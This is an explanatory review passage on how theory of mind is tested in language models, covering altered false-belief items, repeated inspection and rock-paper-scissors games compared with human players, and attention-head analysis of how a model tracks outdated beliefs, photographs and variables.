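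The error may have other causes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. It may therefore be wrong about the bag rather than the belief. Hu and colleagues add that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote fourteen new altered items, because newer models could have trained on Ullman's published ones. They tested Anthropic's Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning, along with GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, and scored both the answer and the explanation. On ten of the items, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 per cent without it, and the other models got between 85 and 90 per cent.

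The remaining four items involved a transparent container or an object that lay on top of something instead of inside it. Every model scored zero on all four, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the two with transparent containers. In one of the four items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he returns. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary.

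De Haan and colleagues argue that these items require the reader to picture the scene, and that reasoning makes models more reliable without giving them a new ability. The flower item is somewhat ambiguous, since Adu might head for the chest before he notices the suitcase. The researchers did not test people on the items, so they could not show how often people would give the same answer.

A simpler shortcut is to repeat the only answer the story mentions. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a small language model got 94 per cent of items right when it could do this. When the stories mentioned two colours, it scored 28 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between them. Adding another possible answer exposed the shortcut, just as adding a third location to the Maxi test exposed children who simply expected Maxi to be wrong.

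Language models seem to be poor at judging what another individual can see, which primates do fairly well. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of tasks. Average scores on questions from established tests were mostly between 90 and 100 per cent, but the median on questions about what somebody else perceives was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, which probably lowered their scores.

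### People and language models in the same games

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, fitted rival computational models to players' choices in repeated games, as Devaine's group had done with primates. They used data from 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. They collected the language-model data between August and October 2025 from GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since superseded.

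In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each player played 150 rounds against a computer program acting as the employer. In some runs, the researchers asked the language model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

Sohail and colleagues fitted three learning models. A reward learner repeats choices that were rewarded. A first-order player tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that. A second-order player also accounts for how its own choices affect the employer. The researchers compared these models with one that chooses at fixed rates without learning. They then had the best-fitting learning model play the game to see whether it behaved like the player it was meant to describe.

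| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked | Rounds worked by the fitted model | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order | 34% | 35% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Second-order | 34% | 32% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learner | 5% | 59% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Second-order | 47% | 44% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | Reward learner | 1% | 66% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | First-order | 40% | 34% | 0.50 |
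| Gemini | No learning model beat fixed rates | – | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini, asked to predict | Second-order | 23% | 26% | 0.45 |

GPT-5 earned about as much as people, as did GPT-4.1 when asked to predict. Every other group earned less. Asking for a prediction raised the payoff of all three models that the researchers tested with and without this request.

The label "reward learner" fits GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek badly. They shirked almost every time, whereas the fitted learner ended up working on most rounds. It ranked first because the other models described them even worse. A researcher who looked only at the ranking would have credited both with a kind of learning they hardly showed.

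The label "second-order" should also be treated with caution. When Gemini had to predict the employer's move, the second-order model fitted its choices best, but Gemini's predictions were right less often than chance. The second-order model is also close to influence learning, which fitted the apes best in Devaine's games and may be only a behavioural rule.

In rock-paper-scissors, players had 40 rounds against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 did better than people against all three. As the opponent became more sophisticated, GPT-5's score rose, people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. The k-ToM ladder fitted GPT-5 best. A model in which the player keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's level fitted both people and DeepSeek best, even though DeepSeek did much worse than people against the level-2 program.

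The conditions also differed. Every prompt to a language model listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

### Looking inside the network

Companies do not let outsiders inspect the networks of models such as GPT-5, so Sohail and colleagues had to work from choices alone, as researchers do with animals. Downloadable models allow more direct tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained decoders on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The decoders could identify the character's belief and the true situation separately. When the researchers shifted the activity along the directions the decoders had found, the models' answers changed, so this information affected their behaviour.

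Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, asked whether the parts of a network that handle false beliefs handle only beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model with 1,920 attention heads, which are components that pass information from earlier words to the current one. They replaced a head's output on one story with its output on a matched story and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

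One group of attention heads signalled that a character's belief was out of date, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers then replaced the belief with a photograph of a food truck that had since moved, much like the photograph test that three-year-olds fail. They also used short computer programs in which one variable either kept its old value or changed along with another. Mostly the same heads signalled that the photograph or variable was out of date.

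The researchers could also transfer the signal between tasks. Adding the signal from photograph questions to belief stories shifted the model's answers by 23.2 points on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 for the belief stories' own signal and 15.6 for the signal from programs. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On questions about programs, the belief signal had only 36 per cent of the effect of the programs' own signal.

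This is direct evidence of an intervening variable, which researchers can only infer from behaviour in most animal experiments. The variable seems to represent that a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is a belief, a photograph or a line of code. A network can therefore pass a false-belief test using a state that is not specifically about minds. Sahin and colleagues caution that other parts of the network may still process beliefs specifically. They used only three kinds of story, each with two possible answers, so the same heads may not play the same role in more varied stories.

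### Which controls carry over

Researchers can fit rival models to the choices of any player, including an artificial agent. Heyes's inanimate control also applies to tests of artificial agents, and Sahin and colleagues used the photographs and computer programs as that control.

Researchers can also use altered items and novel cues to test artificial agents, but novelty is harder to guarantee than with animals because a language model may have trained on the paper that describes the test. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when an update teaches a model the items it failed without changing how it reaches its answers. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed after release. Language models also tend to favour some of the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors" over others, so Sohail and colleagues replaced them with the letters J, Q and Z.

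The usual statistics work poorly for language models because fifty runs of one model with the same prompt are nearly copies of each other, while nine chimpanzees are individuals with different histories. Sohail and colleagues found so little variation between runs that they could interpret the link between fitted parameters and behaviour only in people. Shared ancestry with humans gives some support to mindreading in chimpanzees, but this argument does not apply to language models.

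The goggles test has no good equivalent in text. A researcher can tell a language model that the red goggles are opaque, but this gives away what the chimpanzee has to discover by looking through them. An agent like the one in the food contest could take the test, because it has its own field of view. Researchers would let it discover which of two coloured screens blocks its view, then place the dominant agent behind one of them. They could be certain that the agent being tested had never seen another agent behind either screen.
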